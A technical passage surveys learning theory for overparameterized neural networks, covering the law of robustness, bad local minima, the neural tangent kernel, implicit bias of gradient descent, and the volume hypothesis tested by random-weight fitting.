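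Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that avoiding this sensitivity takes many more parameters. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples with d input numbers each, and its squared training error is below the noise variance s² by at least ε. Then, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithms,

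Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/s) √(nd/p)

With n = 1,000 examples and d = 100 input numbers, about p = 1,000 parameters are enough to fit the labels, but √(nd/p) is 10. Reducing it to 1 takes nd = 100,000 parameters. A linear model has only d parameters, so √(nd/p) equals √n whatever the dimension, and more data make the problem worse.

The law has these main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Otherwise a small, smooth model might fit them perfectly.
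- A small change in the parameters changes the outputs only slightly, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of them. This holds for Gaussian inputs and for points spread evenly over a sphere, scaled to a length of about 1. Mixtures of such distributions also qualify.

The proof starts with one function of Lipschitz constant L and labels that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Isoperimetry prevents the function from being near +1 on a sizable share of inputs and near −1 on another sizable share, so the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N times this bound. A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of about e^p functions, ignoring logarithms, so it is unlikely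 to be able to fit the labels unless p is at least nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke show that this many parameters is also enough by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. Their construction uses n(d + 1) parameters and keeps the Lipschitz constant bounded.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption for inputs in a bounded region, but its bound is then only of order √(n/p), without the factor d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) allows inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original bound still holds if the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. Beyond that it weakens, and for some inputs the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit drops from about nd to about n√d. Bubeck and Sellke had left open whether the law for two-layer networks requires any limit on their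 weights. Shmalo proves in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) that it does not for ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. The law suggests that such examples may be common partly because many networks are too small to fit their training data smoothly. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, does not avoid this limit.

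Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with an experiment by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Accuracy on altered images jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at around 3 million. The images vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels would allow. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is roughly 1 to 10 million, compared with 47 million if every pixel is counted. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, at least ten times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, since the effective dimension and the noise level are both guesses. The experiment also limited how far each pixel could change, while the law uses ordinary Euclidean distance.

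Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which models with random, untrained features stayed sensitive at every size, while another kind of model became robust at about nd parameters. A large Lipschitz constant also does not mean that adversarial examples lie near ordinary inputs. The constant is the function's steepest slope anywhere, and a function can fit noisy data with a steep slope in a few places but an extremely small average slope. An open problem is how the Lipschitz constant and training error together determine accuracy on altered new inputs.

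The limit applies only to models whose training error falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note that a smaller network might avoid the limit if training stops once the error reaches that level, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

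## Overparameterized networks with plentiful data

Theories of interpolation mostly assume a perfect fit and address how well it predicts. When data are plentiful, the difficulty is reaching a good fit. Since 2014, a separate line of research has studied how extra parameters can aid training. Its networks are overparameterized relative to the target, and many of its experiments use fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to memorize.

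### Why a larger network can be easier to train

Finding good weights for a small network can be very hard. Even with a single neuron, the loss can have exponentially many local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss although better weights exist elsewhere. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) reviews proofs that no efficient method can learn every small two-layer network from examples, even if it is allowed to return a larger network. The proofs rely on cryptographic and similar assumptions that certain problems are hard.

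Yet practitioners had noticed that networks larger than necessary train more easily. Livni and colleagues explain this for an extreme case, in which the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. If the earlier weights are random, the hidden outputs for different examples will generally be linearly independent. One can then freeze the earlier layers and fit only the output weights, which is a convex problem without bad local minima. They expect a network this large to overfit in any reasonable scenario, but they take the argument as a sign that training gets easier as networks grow.

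Their experiment used much smaller networks in a teacher–student setup. The teacher had 150 inputs and 60 hidden ReLUs with random weights, and the students had 60, 120, 240 or 480 hidden units. Stochastic gradient descent converged much faster in the wider students. But each step takes about eight times as much computation with 480 units as with 60, so converging in fewer steps does not always take less computation overall.

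### Bad local minima

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, did away with the training set altogether. Their loss is an average over all Gaussian inputs x, which corresponds to unlimited data:

L = ½ E_x[ (Σᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0) − Σⱼ max(vⱼ·x, 0))² ]

The teacher has k hidden units, whose weight vectors vⱼ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The student has n units with weight vectors wᵢ, and all output weights are fixed at 1. A student with n = k can reach zero loss by copying the teacher.

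For each pair of sizes up to 20 units, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points. The share of runs that ended in a bad local minimum was:

| Teacher units | Student of the same size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | none found |

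A training run that seems stuck might only be slow, so the stopping points were checked with exact arithmetic. At each one, the slope was almost zero, the loss curved upward in every direction, and the loss was too high for a global minimum. Together with a limit on how fast the curvature can change, these results prove that a local minimum that isn't global lies very close to each stopping point. The proof covers student networks the same size as their teachers, for teachers with 6 to 20 units. With enough input dimensions, it extends to nearly all teachers of those sizes with random weights.

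These minima are bad only compared with a perfect solution. For 17 units, their average loss was 0.027, about 1 percent of the loss from always predicting the teacher's average output.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out what these minima look like. They tracked the dot products between the weight vectors of the student and teacher units rather than every weight, because the dot products are enough to determine the loss. In a bad minimum, one or more student units point away from the teacher units they should match. The other units turn slightly to compensate, and gradient descent then no longer turns the reversed units around.

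In Safran and Shamir's smallest example, the student and teacher have six units each. Five student units each nearly match a different teacher unit, with a component of 0.99 along it, but they also have a component of 0.31 along the sixth teacher unit. The remaining student unit has a component of −0.60 along the sixth teacher unit, when it should have 1.

Huang and colleagues group the minima by the number of reversed units, and each group has its own level of loss. They simulated training from 10,000 random starting points with a 17-unit teacher:

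| Reversed units | 17-unit student | 18-unit student | 19-unit student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect solution) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

An extra unit helps because it adds directions in which the loss can fall. When the researchers added an inactive unit to a 17-unit student network at a bad minimum, small random changes to the weights were enough for training to escape. But the 18-unit student also has bad minima, with two or more reversed units, that do not come from adding an inactive unit to a smaller student.

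The size of the benefit depends on the training method. In another set of runs with 19 student units, ordinary gradient descent reached the perfect solution 77.5 percent of the time, and 99.5 percent of the time when it also trained the output weights.

The type of unit also matters. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, studied units that square their weighted sum. They proved that all local minima are global for these units, so extra width isn't needed to avoid bad minima. With unlimited data, gradient descent therefore almost surely matches the teacher if the student is at least as wide. A narrower student learns the teacher's strongest directions.

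### Flat channels

Training can also appear to have reached a minimum when it has not. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels along which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Along a channel, the input weights of two hidden units become increasingly similar, while one unit's output weight goes to plus infinity and the other's to minus infinity.

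With a single input x and a smooth activation function σ, such a pair might compute

50σ(1.01x) − 50σ(0.99x) ≈ xσ′(x)

where σ′ is the slope of σ. Output weights of 500 and −500, with input weights of 1.001 and 0.999, give almost the same function. The weights can therefore grow tenfold with hardly any change in the loss. At the end of the channel, the pair acts as a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a factor that also depends on the input. No single ordinary unit in the layer can do this.

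Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks on fixed datasets. A substantial share of runs from standard random starting points entered a channel, especially when the target function was rough. These runs ended with training losses similar to those at ordinary minima, so entering a channel is not necessarily a failure. But because runs can enter channels, a flat loss curve and moderate weights are poor evidence that training has finished.

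### Faster at first, sometimes slower at the end

Wang and Abernethy (2020), in *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, studied a case simple enough to analyze. Student networks learned to match a teacher, a single unit that squares the weighted sum of its inputs. The students had 1, 3 or 10 such units and trained on 200 examples with ten input numbers each. All of them started with tiny weights and made little progress before the loss began to fall quickly. Wider students reached this fast stage sooner, even when each used the step size that suited it best.

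In the slow stage, the student's units barely affect one another, and each unit's component along the teacher's weight vector grows by a nearly constant factor per step. With K units, the combined length of these components starts about √K times as large as with one. In one of the paper's settings, the growth rate is about 0.3 percent per step and a typical starting component is 0.003, so a single unit needs about 1,900 steps to approach the teacher's length of 1. Using ten units saves ln(√10)/0.003 ≈ 380 steps. By this estimate, one unit with starting weights √10 times as large would save as many steps, so the gain comes from the total size of the starting weights.

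Extra parameters can also speed up a linear model without changing what it can represent. Wang and Abernethy cite a 2018 analysis by Arora and colleagues that replaces the weight vector w in a linear regression with a product w₁w₂, where w₁ is a vector and w₂ a number. If ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to w, a small gradient step on both factors changes w by about

−η( w₂²∇L + (w₁·∇L)w₁ )

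The first term is an ordinary step with a step size that changes with w₂. The second adds movement along the current weight vector. Because that vector reflects the direction of earlier steps, the added movement acts somewhat like momentum. The analysis concerns losses that raise the error to a power above 2.

Surplus units can slow the end of training. Suppose a student with squaring units matches the teacher except for one unneeded unit, whose weight vector has length v and is perpendicular to the teacher's. That unit's contribution to the output is proportional to v², so the loss is proportional to v⁴ and its slope to v³. Each halving of v therefore takes about four times as many steps as the one before, and after t steps the loss falls only like 1/t². In a student with a single unit, the remaining error instead shrinks by a roughly constant percentage per step. Small starting weights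 limit this slowdown because they leave little surplus weight to remove.

### Noise that never repeats

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, asked how extra hidden units affect a student network's final error when labels are noisy. The teacher network had M hidden units, the student had M + L, and the labels contained noise of variance σ². The student trained on a new example at every step.

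When only the first layer was trained, extra units did harm. For sigmoidal units and a small step size η, the final error is approximately

(ησ²/2π)(L + M/√3)

For a teacher with four units, four surplus units in the student multiply the error by about 2.7. The surplus units have no teacher units to match and only fit noise. The error grew the same way in networks with linear units and ReLUs, and weight decay did not help in any case tried.

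This error arises because each step moves the weights a little in response to the noise in the latest example, and the movement never dies out while the step size stays fixed. It does not come from memorization, since no example is used twice. Smaller steps reduce the error but require more examples. Even when Goldt and colleagues made the step size inversely proportional to the student's width, the error grew with width before leveling off.

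Training both layers changed the result. With sigmoidal units, wider students now had lower error, because several student units specialized in the same teacher unit and the output weights averaged their noisy estimates. For a teacher with one hidden unit and output weight v⋆, a student with K units has a final error of about

ησ²v⋆² / (2√3πK)

so doubling the width halves the error. With linear units and ReLUs, the error stayed the same as width increased. The training algorithm was stochastic gradient descent throughout, so the algorithm alone cannot determine whether extra width helps.

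Goldt and colleagues also repeated the first-layer experiments with finite training sets. Large sets gave results similar to those from unlimited data, but as the sets got smaller, students wider than the teacher reached the lowest final error.

### The neural tangent kernel

In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved that gradient descent can reduce the training loss of a sufficiently wide network to zero. These theorems are about training, but they assume a finite dataset and far more parameters than examples, so they belong to the data-poor regime.

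Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, consider a network with m hidden ReLUs:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(wᵣ·x, 0)

Each output weight aᵣ is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the input weights wᵣ, to reduce the squared loss on n examples whose inputs have norm 1.

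In a very wide network, tiny changes to many units add up to a large change in the output, so no single unit has to move far. Hardly any units then switch on or off for a given training input, and the output depends almost linearly on the changes in the weights. Training becomes a kernel method, with features fixed by the random starting weights. Its measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. For this network, the kernel for two training inputs at an angle θ is

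Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ)(π − θ)/2π

The factor (π − θ)/2π is the share of random units that are active for both inputs. The kernel equals 1/2 for an input paired with itself, 1/6 for inputs at 60 degrees, and zero for perpendicular inputs.

If e is the list of errors on the n training examples, each step of gradient descent changes it to approximately

e ← (I − ηH)e

where I is the identity matrix. With a small enough step size, every component of the error shrinks toward zero as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H, written λ₀, is positive. This is the case whenever no two inputs are parallel. Du and colleagues proved in 2018 that the loss then goes to zero with high probability if the width is at least of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, leaving out factors for the scale of the starting weights and the chance of failure.

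For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ hidden units. Zhang and colleagues' network, with one layer of 512 units, fitted more than 99 percent of 50,000 random labels, so the theorem requires vastly more width than training seems to need. The theorem also describes a network whose features barely change during training, unlike ordinary networks, which learn their features.

The conditions on width and step size depend on the inputs but not on whether the labels are true. The theorem therefore also holds for random labels, so it cannot explain why a network trained on true labels generalizes.

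### Telling true labels from random ones

Arora and colleagues recovered the difference by looking at how the labels line up with the kernel. Let λᵢ and vᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H, and y the list of labels. After k steps, the total squared training error is approximately

Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)²

Gradient descent quickly fits the part of the labels along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue. If ηλᵢ is 0.1, only 0.5 percent of the error along that eigenvector remains after 50 steps. If ηλᵢ is 0.001, 95 percent remains, and getting down to 0.5 percent takes about 5,300 steps.

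On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the true labels lay mainly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. This explains why the networks in the 2016 experiments fit random labels more slowly, at least for networks wide enough for the kernel description to hold.

The same quantities give a bound on the average loss on new cases. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, and leaving out a term that shrinks as data accumulate, the bound is

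√(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n), where yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ

The sum is approximately the squared distance that the weights travel during training. The weights move only a little to fit labels that line up with the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and the networks in that neighborhood of the starting point have low Rademacher complexity. The size of this neighborhood depends on the labels, unlike the complexity of the whole class of networks.

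For random labels of +1 and −1, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. These eigenvalues average 1/2, so the sum is at least 2n and the bound is about 2 or more. For labels that are a linear function β·x, with β of length 1, Arora and colleagues prove that yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9 for any number of examples, so with 10,000 examples the bound is at most about 0.042.

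The bound does not depend on the network's width and can be computed from the data before training. In the experiments, the bound and the test error both rose as the share of random labels increased. The bound also covers some nonlinear targets, such as sums of even powers of linear functions. But its proof requires enormous width, as the convergence theorem does, so the bound explains generalization only for networks that do not learn new features.

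### Why one pass leaves no gap

If training uses each example only once, the number of parameters cannot create a generalization gap. Let wₜ be the weights after t steps and z the next example. The weights were set before z was drawn, so z is a new case for the network, and its expected loss is the true loss:

E[ loss(wₜ; z) | wₜ ] = true loss(wₜ)

When each training example is new to the network, the loss recorded just before each update is an unbiased measure of performance on new data. If the true error rate stays near 10 percent over 10,000 successive examples, the average error recorded over them will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. The calculation is the same whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Language models trained in a single pass over their text meet this condition.

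This holds only for losses measured before the update. A large network may partly memorize an example while training on it, and could then do better on examples it has already seen than on new ones. A small gap also does not imply a low error. A network trained in a single pass over 100 photographs has no gap by this measure, but it will probably have learned very little.

### The two regimes side by side

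The students with ten squaring units and ten inputs, which have 100 weights, show how different the sets of perfect solutions can be. Wang and Abernethy note that, with unlimited data, the loss is zero exactly when every student unit's weight vector is a multiple of the teacher's and the squares of the multipliers sum to 1. These solutions form a nine-dimensional surface, and all of them compute the same function.

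With only ten examples, subtracting the number of constraints from the number of parameters gives a 90-dimensional surface. Moving along 45 of these dimensions mixes the units without changing the function. Moving along the other 45 changes the network's predictions on new inputs, but the network still fits the ten training examples perfectly.

| | Data-poor regime | Data-rich regime |
|---|---|---|
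| Solutions with zero loss | A surface with about as many dimensions as parameters minus constraints; solutions can disagree on new data | Versions of the target that differ by symmetries, split units or redundant copies; all compute the same function |
| What can go wrong | A perfect fit predicts badly | Training stops at a bad local minimum or becomes very slow |
| Role of noise | The network can memorize it | It does not repeat, but it keeps disturbing the weights unless the step size shrinks |
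| What extra width buys | Room to fit any labels, and often a better choice among perfect fits | Ways out of bad minima, often faster early progress, and sometimes averaging of noise |

The right-hand column describes targets that the network can represent exactly. When the network cannot represent the target exactly, some error remains even with unlimited data, and a wider network may reduce that error simply by representing the target better.

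### Reused examples against fresh ones

*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) links the two regimes by comparing two training runs of the same network. One run reuses a fixed training set for many epochs, and the other receives fresh examples at every step. After the same number of steps,

test error with reused examples = test error with fresh examples + bootstrap error

The bootstrap error is whatever reuse adds. During the first epoch the two runs are equivalent, because no example has yet come back.

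In experiments with many network designs on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the bootstrap error was small in realistic settings. The paper concludes that how well a network generalizes from a fixed training set depends largely on how fast it would learn from unlimited data. This would help explain why the same designs and training methods work well in both cases. A change that speeds up learning on fresh data should also lower test error when data are scarce, as long as reusing the data still adds little error.

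The bootstrap error can be low even when the generalization gap is high. Suppose a network reaches zero training error on a fixed set and 12 percent test error, while its twin trained on fresh data reaches 11 percent test error. The generalization gap is 12 points, but the bootstrap error, which is the difference between the two test errors, is only 1 point. With completely random labels in ten classes, both networks have a test error of 90 percent, so the bootstrap error is zero even if the first network memorizes its training set and has a gap of 90 points. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* points out that, for this reason, stability bounds cannot tightly bound the bootstrap error.

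The comparison leaves two questions in place of one: why networks learn quickly from fresh data, and why repeated examples work almost as well as new ones. The answer to the second probably changes when labels are noisy. In the double descent experiments, ResNets trained for many epochs on partly wrong labels got worse on new images as they began to fit the errors. A network that sees each wrong label only once has much less opportunity to memorize it, so reusing examples should add more error when labels are noisy than when they are correct.

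## What selects one solution among many

When data are scarce, a network can fit every training example in a huge number of ways, most of which predict badly. Suppose a task has 128 possible inputs and two classes, and the training set covers 64 of the inputs. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, ways to label the other 64, and on average they get half the labels wrong. Yet training often finds one of the few labelings that predict well.

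Gradient descent may steer toward solutions that generalize well, or the architecture may already favor them. If most parameter settings that fit the data also generalize well, almost any training method would find a good one. Researchers have tested these explanations against each other by comparing trained networks with networks whose random weights happen to fit the data.

### Gradient descent and wide margins

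With a squared loss, gradient descent on a linear model that starts at zero reaches the minimum-norm solution. Classifiers usually train on a different loss. For two classes labeled +1 and −1, the logistic loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−u)), with u = y(w·x)

If some weights classify every example correctly, doubling them lowers the loss further. No finite weights minimize the loss, so they keep growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the direction in which they grow. For any data that a linear classifier can separate, any starting point and any small enough step size, they proved that the weights after t steps are

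w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector for which y(w·x) is at least 1 on every example, and ρ(t) grows too slowly to affect the final direction. ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example.

Suppose class +1 has two examples, at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and class −1 has their mirror images through the origin. The weights (4, 0) classify all four correctly, but two of the examples lie only 0.5 from the boundary. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength of roughly e^(−u), where u is its class label times the dot product of the weights and the example. For the two positive examples, u is 2 and 6, so the nearer one pulls about 50 times as hard and turns the weights toward (1, 1). In that direction, all four examples are 1.41 from the boundary. As the weights grow, the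 nearest examples increasingly dominate.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, points out that margin bounds can then explain why the classifier generalizes. But the classifier approaches the maximum margin very slowly. After t steps, the loss has shrunk like 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction has shrunk only like 1/log t, so halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

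This may explain why further training can help even after a network fits all its data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, training error fell from 0.07 percent to zero and validation error fell from 9.1 to 8.9 percent. Validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident. Among the epochs they list, validation loss was lowest at epoch 50, but validation error was still 12.4 percent then, so stopping at the lowest loss would have given a worse classifier.

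The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under extra conditions, a single trained layer of a ReLU network. In a full network, many different solutions can share the largest margin, so the margin alone cannot determine which one training reaches. The preference for the largest margin also depends on the algorithm. Adding momentum did not change it, but in one example Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, still gave a different boundary after two million epochs.

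### Low-rank solutions

Gradient descent also favors certain solutions in matrix factorization, where the task is to recover a table of numbers from a few of its entries or other measurements. The model represents the table as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁, and gradient descent adjusts both. Even if the matrices are large enough to represent any table, training from small starting values tends to find one of low rank. A table has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and a higher rank if producing it requires adding several such tables.

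A single number shows why. Suppose σ is the product of L equal factors u. The slope of the loss with respect to each factor is proportional to u^(L−1), and so is the effect on σ of moving a factor. The speed at which σ changes is therefore proportional to

u^(2L−2) = σ^(2−2/L)

The speed does not depend on σ with one factor, is proportional to σ with two, and is proportional to σ^(4/3) with three. A matrix's singular values, which measure the strengths of its patterns, behave the same way. If the data pull equally on patterns of strength 0.1 and 0.01, the stronger one grows 10 times as fast with two factors and 22 times as fast with three. The strongest patterns can therefore fit the data before the others have grown noticeably. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in theory and experiments that adding factors strengthens the tendency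 toward low-rank solutions and often makes recovery more accurate.

It is less clear whether any norm can describe this preference. Consider a table with the rows (1, 2) and (2, ?):

| Rule for filling in the missing entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 0 |
| Smallest sum of singular values (nuclear norm) | 1 |
| Lowest rank | 4 |

Gradient descent that adjusts the matrix entries directly, starting from zero, leaves the missing entry at 0. When the matrix is instead written as a product of two matrices, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that training with tiny starting values and tiny steps minimizes the nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues gave evidence against using simple norms to describe which solution training reaches. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) supports an alternative in which training acts as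 a greedy search for a low-rank fit, which would set the missing entry to 4. The same algorithm can therefore reach different solutions depending on how the model arranges its parameters, so the roles of algorithm and architecture are not fully separate.

### Architectures that favor simple functions

One can study the architecture alone by skipping training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions on its 128 possible inputs, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

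If all functions were equally likely, it is very unlikely that any would have appeared twice. Instead, some came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸)

which gives the most common one a probability of about 1 percent. Extended to all the functions, the curve spans 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. One reason is that a simple function leaves many parameters free. If the last unit's threshold is high enough, for example, the output is always 0 whatever the other parameters are. Valle Pérez and colleagues also cite a theorem about simple input–output maps, which limits the probability of a function f to

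P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the function's complexity and a and b depend on the map. The theorem does not prove that a network favors some functions over others, only that any strong preference must be for simple ones. The researchers found a similar pattern in a convolutional network that labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

If training picked at random from the parameter settings that fit the data, this preference would give a PAC-Bayes guarantee. Let P(U) be the probability that random parameters fit all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error ε of such a random fit then satisfies

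−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Let P(U) be the probability that a network with random parameters fits every training label. With 1,000 training examples, a P(U) of 10⁻⁵⁰ guarantees an error of at most 12 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For random two-class labels, P(U) is typically no more than about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and at that value the limit is 51 percent. The guarantee assumes that gradient descent samples almost evenly from the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly.

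### Weakening the preference for simplicity

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the preference for simple functions to test whether that preference, rather than some other property, explained the networks' good predictions. They used ten-layer networks of tanh units, whose outputs rise smoothly from −1 to 1. In such networks, a wider spread of random weights makes complex functions more likely. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted every label, then tested them on the rest.

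On simple targets, networks whose initial weights had a spread of 1 did much better than those with a spread of 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. A method that was equally likely to choose any function that fit the data did no better than guessing.

The networks with the wider spread were still strongly biased toward simplicity, with the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows roughly like 2^K. If each function's probability falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a simple or a complex function. If the probability falls only like 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

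Changing the starting weights also changes how training proceeds, so this experiment alone cannot separate architecture from algorithm. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome without simulating any training. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so they estimated the share of fits with complexity K as proportional to

P(K) · (1 − ε_K)^m

where P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, and ε_K is the error of the best functions of that complexity. The estimates closely matched the complexity of the functions that training found, for both weight spreads and several sizes of training set.

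The work's preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), reports a similar loss of accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images as the weight spread increased. The researchers could not calculate the full prediction for these images. They address only why large networks generalize at all, not why one good network beats another. Their results do not exclude a useful bias in gradient descent. There is a separate dispute over whether calling a function simple explains its success.

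### Drawing weights until they fit

The volume hypothesis is that, among parameter settings with zero training error, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that do not. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small, separate minima can add up to a large volume, so the settings that generalize well need not form one large region.

The number of examples should matter a great deal. Suppose one in a million parameter settings has an error of 2 percent and all the rest have 50 percent. A setting with error ε survives n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. Good settings then make up this share of the perfect fits:

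| Training examples | Share of perfect fits that are good |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08% |
| 20 | 41% |
| 30 | 99.8% |

Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, prove that as training examples are added, the average volume of perfect fits that generalize poorly shrinks exponentially relative to the average volume of all perfect fits. The rate depends on how common good parameter settings were before training, but not directly on the number of parameters. Applying the result to a particular training set also requires assuming that bad fits do not tend to make up a smaller share when there are more perfect fits overall.

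In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues tested whether networks need gradient descent to generalize. They drew random weights until a network fitted its training data, a method they called Guess and Check. It works only for tiny datasets, because with two classes, random guessing fits 16 labels about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 labels about once in 4 billion. They found that, at similar values of a normalized loss, the randomly drawn networks generalized about as well as trained ones, and concluded that gradient descent has only a secondary effect on generalization.

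Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this similarity to the starting weights. They repeated the comparison on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, using 2,000 networks for each method. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, trained networks averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy and random fits 82.8 percent. Such large weights produce large scores, so the loss falls almost to zero once the network fits the data, and training nearly stops while the margins are still narrow. With a standard starting scale, trained networks reached 96.3 percent. The random fits did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change the classes they predict.

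Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random networks that already fitted the training data, and further training nearly always improved test accuracy. Increasing width improved the accuracy and margins of trained networks but left the accuracy of random fits about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Extra depth usually made random fits less accurate and either lowered or did not change the accuracy of trained networks, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

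### When random fits provably fail

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that Guess and Check can generalize worse than gradient descent. They studied matrix factorization, including versions with tanh and some other nonlinear units between the matrices. As the matrices get wider, with the tolerance on the training loss held fixed, the solutions Guess and Check finds become no better than random draws that ignore the data.

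In a very wide factorization, each entry of the product is a sum of many small random contributions, so the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Fitting the measured entries of the table therefore gives no information about the rest. By contrast, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the table in the two-matrix linear case if it starts from small enough weights and the measurements are suitable.

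In experiments on 5-by-5 tables with 15 measurements, random fits improved with depth and deteriorated with width. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so if the true table has rank one, random fits approach it as the number of matrices grows. This theorem assumes linear units and a rank-one target, which deep products already tend to produce. Peleg and Hein found that more depth gave worse results on images, so the effect of depth appears to depend on the task or the experimental setup.

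Good solutions can also be easy to find even when they are rare. *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a model with random features and trainable weights of +1 or −1. Even when this model is highly overparameterized, there are exponentially more isolated solutions that generalize poorly than solutions in dense regions that generalize well. Efficient algorithms still find these dense regions, although sampling evenly from all solutions takes exponentially long.

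### From 30 examples to 600

Other evidence supports the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues estimated the volume of solutions with simulation methods from molecular physics, and in 2026 they reported that typical fits in many models generalized as well as trained networks or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noted that these experiments used much more data than Peleg and Hein's, which used at most 32 examples, and set out to test dataset sizes in between.

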